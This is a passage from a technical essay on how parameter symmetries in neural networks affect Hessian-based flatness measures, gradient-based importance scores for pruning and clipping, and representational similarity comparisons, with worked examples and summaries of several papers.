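Dong and Cheng achieve this with the prediction metric, which measures a weight change by its effect on the outputs. Their effective Hessian is the Hessian of the loss on the quotient. The curvature in a given direction is the second derivative of the loss along a geodesic, the curved-space counterpart of a straight line, divided by the squared speed. For the two-weight network with input 1, distance is the change in the slope z = ab, and the loss is ½(z − 3)², so the curvature is 1 at every setting.

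The calculation needs a correction in other coordinates. If we describe each slope by its balanced weights (s, s), then z = s². At slope 2, the second derivative of the loss with respect to s is 6, and a unit change in s has squared length 8. Dividing gives 0.75. But s does not change at a constant rate along a geodesic, and correcting for this raises the second derivative to 8 and the curvature to 1. The correction is zero at stationary points of the loss.

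| Measure of curvature for 3x | At (3, 1) | At (6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue of H | 10 | 36.25 |
| Top eigenvalue without the orbit direction | 10 | 36.25 |
| Top eigenvalue for relative changes | 18 | 18 |
| Smallest top eigenvalue on the orbit | 6 | 6 |
| Quotient Hessian, prediction metric | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the ordinary Hessian, the quotient Hessian corresponds to gradient flow in the prediction metric. Near a perfect fit, this flow shrinks the slope error at rate 1 everywhere on the orbit, while ordinary gradient flow shrinks it at rate 10 near (3, 1) and at rate 36.25 near (6, 0.5). Dong and Cheng prove more generally that if the quotient curvature is at least μ near a minimum, the excess loss under gradient flow in the prediction metric falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

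With squared error and the prediction metric, the quotient Hessian gives the same flatness for every regular network that fits the data perfectly, so it cannot distinguish those that generalize from those that do not. If the squared error is averaged over n examples and halved, the Hessian at a perfect fit is (1/n)JᵀJ. This is also the matrix of the prediction metric, so every eigenvalue of the quotient Hessian is 1. A different loss or quotient metric avoids this, but the choice of metric then needs its own justification.

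In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa uses a quotient version of the Hessian's trace to rebuild the argument that flatness leads to generalization. If a linearized version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the quotient is stable at a perfect fit, the trace is bounded. A small trace limits how abruptly the function changes with its input, and that smoothness gives a generalization bound.

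The first step is the least secure for ordinary gradient descent, because stability depends on where the weights lie on the orbit, as (3, 1) and (6, 0.5) show. Stability in ordinary training therefore need not imply stability on the quotient.

Choosing a sharpness measure is harder for transformers because their attention layers allow general changes of basis. Correcting individual weights for scale would not be enough, as the rotated linear network shows. In *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Miyagawa reports a recent argument that meaningful sharpness in transformers requires a quotient construction. Miyagawa's own theorem for transformers assumes that the group acts freely and properly, in addition to the earlier condition on the projected training steps.

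### Dong and Cheng's experiments

Dong and Cheng test their account on small networks of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)², using synthetic data. The matrix Q determines the function of such a network, so they compare quantities computed from the weights with quantities computed from Q. They plot the results but do not tabulate effect sizes.

In the first experiment, they train a network to almost zero error, then permute and rescale its hidden units to produce equivalent weights. Rescaling visibly changes the small eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, while the Hessian with respect to Q stays the same to numerical precision, which follows from the mathematics. If the loss was squared error, as their remarks on the second experiment suggest, the Hessian with respect to Q would be the same for every network, equivalent or not.

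They also report that the ordinary Hessian's spectrum becomes invariant once they project out the rescaling directions. This is not true in general, even in their own model. With one unit and the input 1, the settings (a, w) = (1, 1) and (0.25, 2) compute the same function, but at a perfect fit the remaining eigenvalue is 5 for the first and 17 for the second.

**Curvature and training speed.** The second experiment uses logistic loss, whose Hessian does vary with Q. Dong and Cheng start from a partly trained network, compare nearby weight settings, and measure how fast the loss falls in a short run of gradient descent. The trace, overall size and smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to Q track this speed better than condition numbers of the ordinary Hessian do.

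The comparison is uneven because a condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and does not measure their overall size. A fairer test would also use the trace of the ordinary Hessian. The equivalent networks in this experiment differed only by permutations and mild rescalings and trained at nearly the same speed. A larger rescaling would change the speed of gradient descent without changing Q, so no quantity computed from Q could predict the difference.

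The third experiment has too few examples to determine Q, so different random starts lead to different matrices that fit almost perfectly. Networks with similar weight norms can have very different Q, which is good evidence that weight norm is a poor guide to which function training has found.

Dong and Cheng add a theorem about which solution training selects, but it has little content. It assumes that some complexity measure is constant on a connected set of solutions and has a unique minimizer there, which is possible only if the set contains a single point.

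### Gradients as measures of importance

Engineers use gradient sizes to decide which parts of a network to remove, which training examples' influence to limit for privacy, and where a LoRA adapter needs more capacity. With target 3, the gradient of the two-weight network is (−1, −2) at (2, 1), so b appears twice as important as a. At (0.5, 4), which gives the same predictions, the gradient is (−4, −0.5), so a appears eight times as important as b.

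Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* (November 2026) audits such decisions in trained models. Each audit rewrites a model with an exact symmetry, checks that its predictions have not changed, and compares the gradient-based decisions before and after. The models include DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA language classifiers, an image classifier, GPT-2 in two sizes, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and six LoRA adapters.

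The main transformation is the familiar rescaling of a head's query and key weights, or of its value and output weights. Each head gets its own factor c, between 0.125 and 10. In 66 single-layer audits of the language classifiers, Kim ranked the heads by gradient norm before and after the transformation. The median overlap between the two top-three lists was 1/3, so typically one of the three heads stayed in the top three. Picking three of 12 heads at random would give an average overlap of 1/4.

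The effect on pruning can be large. Kim applied the query-key rewrite to every layer of an ELECTRA model that classifies movie-review sentences as positive or negative with 95.18% accuracy. Removing the 22 lowest-ranked of its 144 heads reduced accuracy to 50.92% when the ranking used the original weights, and to 94.84% when it used the rewritten ones. This accuracy gap was the largest in 14 such audits, although the two sets of removed heads differed in only four members. Since the original weights gave the worse result here, undoing an artificial rescaling does not necessarily improve a gradient ranking.

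The rewrites also affect gradient clipping, which caps the influence of each example in private training. With the threshold set at the original median gradient norm, they changed the clipping decision for a median of 20.8% of examples. In the worst audits they changed it for 50%, which is what happens when every gradient grows past the threshold.

These scale factors are deliberately extreme. In separate tests on DistilBERT, Kim varied their range:

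| Range of scale factors | Average top-three overlap | Clipping decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.79 | 3.4% |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.61 | 10.0% |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.51 | 19.0% |

In the eight public models Kim measured, balancing the pairs would require factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, a narrower range than in the mildest test. Three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning left a summary measure of DistilBERT's imbalance unchanged to three decimal places. The audits therefore do not show that gradient rankings of untouched models are usually very inaccurate. Larger rescalings do occur in practice, because some compression methods shift scale between weight matrices before pruning. Even factors between 0.5 and 2 produced an accuracy gap of 17.9 percentage points when Kim pruned a RoBERTa paraphrase-detection model.

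The failure also affects only some gradient scores. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient cancels the scale factor, and common pruning methods use such products. Gradients with respect to the input pixels are unaffected too, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

### Any ranking is possible

Kim proves that gradient norms can put the parts of a network in any order without changing its function. Suppose each part has two blocks of weights that can trade scale, and let p and q be the squared gradient norms of the two blocks. After rescaling by c, the squared score of the part is

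pc² + q/c²

If p and q are positive, this takes every value from its minimum, 2√(pq), upward. We can therefore produce any chosen ranking by assigning the parts different targets in the desired order, all above the largest of their minimum values. Solving for c gives the scale factor for each part, and all the targets can be reached at once because the parts can be rescaled independently.

Kim used this construction to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in a layer of DistilBERT without changing any prediction. The factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53.

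The theorem requires parts that can be rescaled independently. When several query heads share a key head, it applies to whole groups of heads instead of single heads.

### Invariant scores

Kim proposes several replacements. The two-weight network with target 3 shows how they behave:

| Score | At (2, 1) | At (4, 0.5) | Invariant under any change of basis inside the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.24 | 4.03 | No |
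| Gradient norm after balancing | 2 | 2 | No |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 2.83 | 2.83 | No |
| Quotient gradient norm | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Output change when the whole product is removed | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The third score multiplies the norm of each block by the norm of its gradient, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. At both settings, a and b contribute 2 each, so the score does not rank one above the other. This is reasonable because the function does not determine which matters more.

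The quotient score treats a matrix product M = BA as a single object. It is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to M, restricted to changes that keep the rank of M at r. One can compute it from the ordinary gradients D_A and D_B of the two factors:

score² = tr(P⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr(Q⁻¹D_BᵀD_B) − tr(Q⁻¹ΨᵀP⁻¹Ψ)

where P = BᵀB, Q = AAᵀ and Ψ = D_A Aᵀ. At (2, 1) the three terms are 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 1, the size of the error. The only matrices to invert are r × r.

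This score does not rank the r hidden coordinates inside the product, and Kim shows why no such ranking could be invariant. If A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, deleting the first hidden coordinate removes a component of size 1 from the product. If we first change the hidden basis by the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), the product stays the same, but deleting the first coordinate now removes a component of size √10. For r of at least 2 and factors of full rank, Kim proves that the size of the removed component can be any value greater than or equal to the smallest nonzero singular value of M.

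The disagreement affected accuracy less for LoRA adapters than for whole heads. Pruning a quarter of the rank coordinates in adapted DistilBERT models removed substantially different coordinates before and after the rewrite, but the median accuracy gap was only 0.34 percentage points.

The quotient score can still change under symmetries that involve other weights. For example, if a normalization layer scales its outputs by learned gains, one can double the gains and halve every matrix that multiplies those outputs. This doubles the gradient with respect to each value-output product in the attention layer that follows, which could change how that layer's heads rank against heads in other layers.

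In the 66 single-layer audits, balancing, the weight-times-gradient score and direct removal of heads all selected the same top three heads before and after the rewrite. Balancing also gave the same pruning decisions before and after the rewrite in all 14 whole-model audits. These results confirm that the methods work as designed, but a score that did not depend on the model at all would pass the same test. Kim notes that heads chosen after balancing can still be the wrong ones to remove. Deleting a head and measuring the change in the output is a more direct way to find out which heads to remove, but it requires an extra run of the model for each head.

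### Hidden activity can change while outputs stay fixed

Researchers also compare networks, or networks and brains, by their internal activity. They commonly present the same inputs to both systems and measure, within each system, how similar the activity patterns are for every pair of inputs. In a network, these measurements form the representational similarity matrix, whose entries are the inner products of the hidden activations. Researchers consider two systems similar if the entries of their matrices correlate strongly.

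Rescaling a ReLU unit changes this matrix. Suppose one hidden unit has activation 1 on inputs 1 and 2 and 0 on input 3, while another has activation 0 on input 1 and 1 on inputs 2 and 3. The activation vector for input 2 then has inner product 1 with the vectors for inputs 1 and 3. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves every output unchanged. But it raises the inner product for inputs 1 and 2 to 9 and leaves the one for inputs 2 and 3 at 1, so input 2 now appears much closer to input 1 than to input 3.

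*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, published in September 2026 by Theiss, Braun, Saxe and Grant, works out how much parameter symmetries can change hidden representations in networks with one hidden layer. The symmetries they consider change hidden activity by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The similarity matrix is a weighted sum with one term per distinct feature. For ReLU units, rescaling alone can give these terms any positive weights.

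Their orbits are larger than those considered so far, because they also connect settings through duplicate units and units that have no effect on the output. A unit with zero outgoing weights can have any activations. If we add such a unit to the example, with activation 10 on inputs 1 and 3, the inner product for that pair rises from 0 to 100 and dominates the matrix. The network still computes the same function, but its weights are no longer at a regular point.

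Theiss and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference matrix grows with width until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, as with 100 typical images of 784 pixels, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 images, this requires at most 4,949 units beyond the minimum needed to compute the function.

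They illustrate this with the XOR task, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Training small ReLU networks from random starts gave six solutions in two families, and the similarity matrices of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. They then took a network from one family, added a unit with zero outgoing weight, and duplicated and rescaled that unit. This made the network's similarity matrix resemble that of the other family without changing the network's function.

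A similarity score, high or low, therefore does not show whether two networks compute the same thing. The same applies to comparisons with brain recordings. Standardizing each unit's activity would remove the effect of rescaling, but duplicate units and units without outgoing weights would still distort the comparison.

As a remedy, Theiss and colleagues study choosing the equivalent network with the smallest total squared weights. For a ReLU unit with nonzero incoming weights w and outgoing weights a, this choice makes ‖w‖ and ‖a‖ equal, so the feature's weight in the similarity matrix is proportional to its contribution ‖w‖‖a‖ to the function. Units that don't affect the output disappear. Under further conditions, which the six XOR solutions meet, all the smallest-norm networks share one similarity matrix, whatever their width.

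Whether trained networks come close to this choice depends on the training method. Weight decay favors small norms, but gradient flow without it preserves any imbalance in the initial weights. The theory also covers only one hidden layer and does not establish how much similarity scores vary among networks trained in practice. Other researchers have found similar representations in networks with different architectures and tasks, and one explanation is that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Theiss and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a network with spare width can represent even a difficult function in many ways. Training or architecture must also favor some of those representations.
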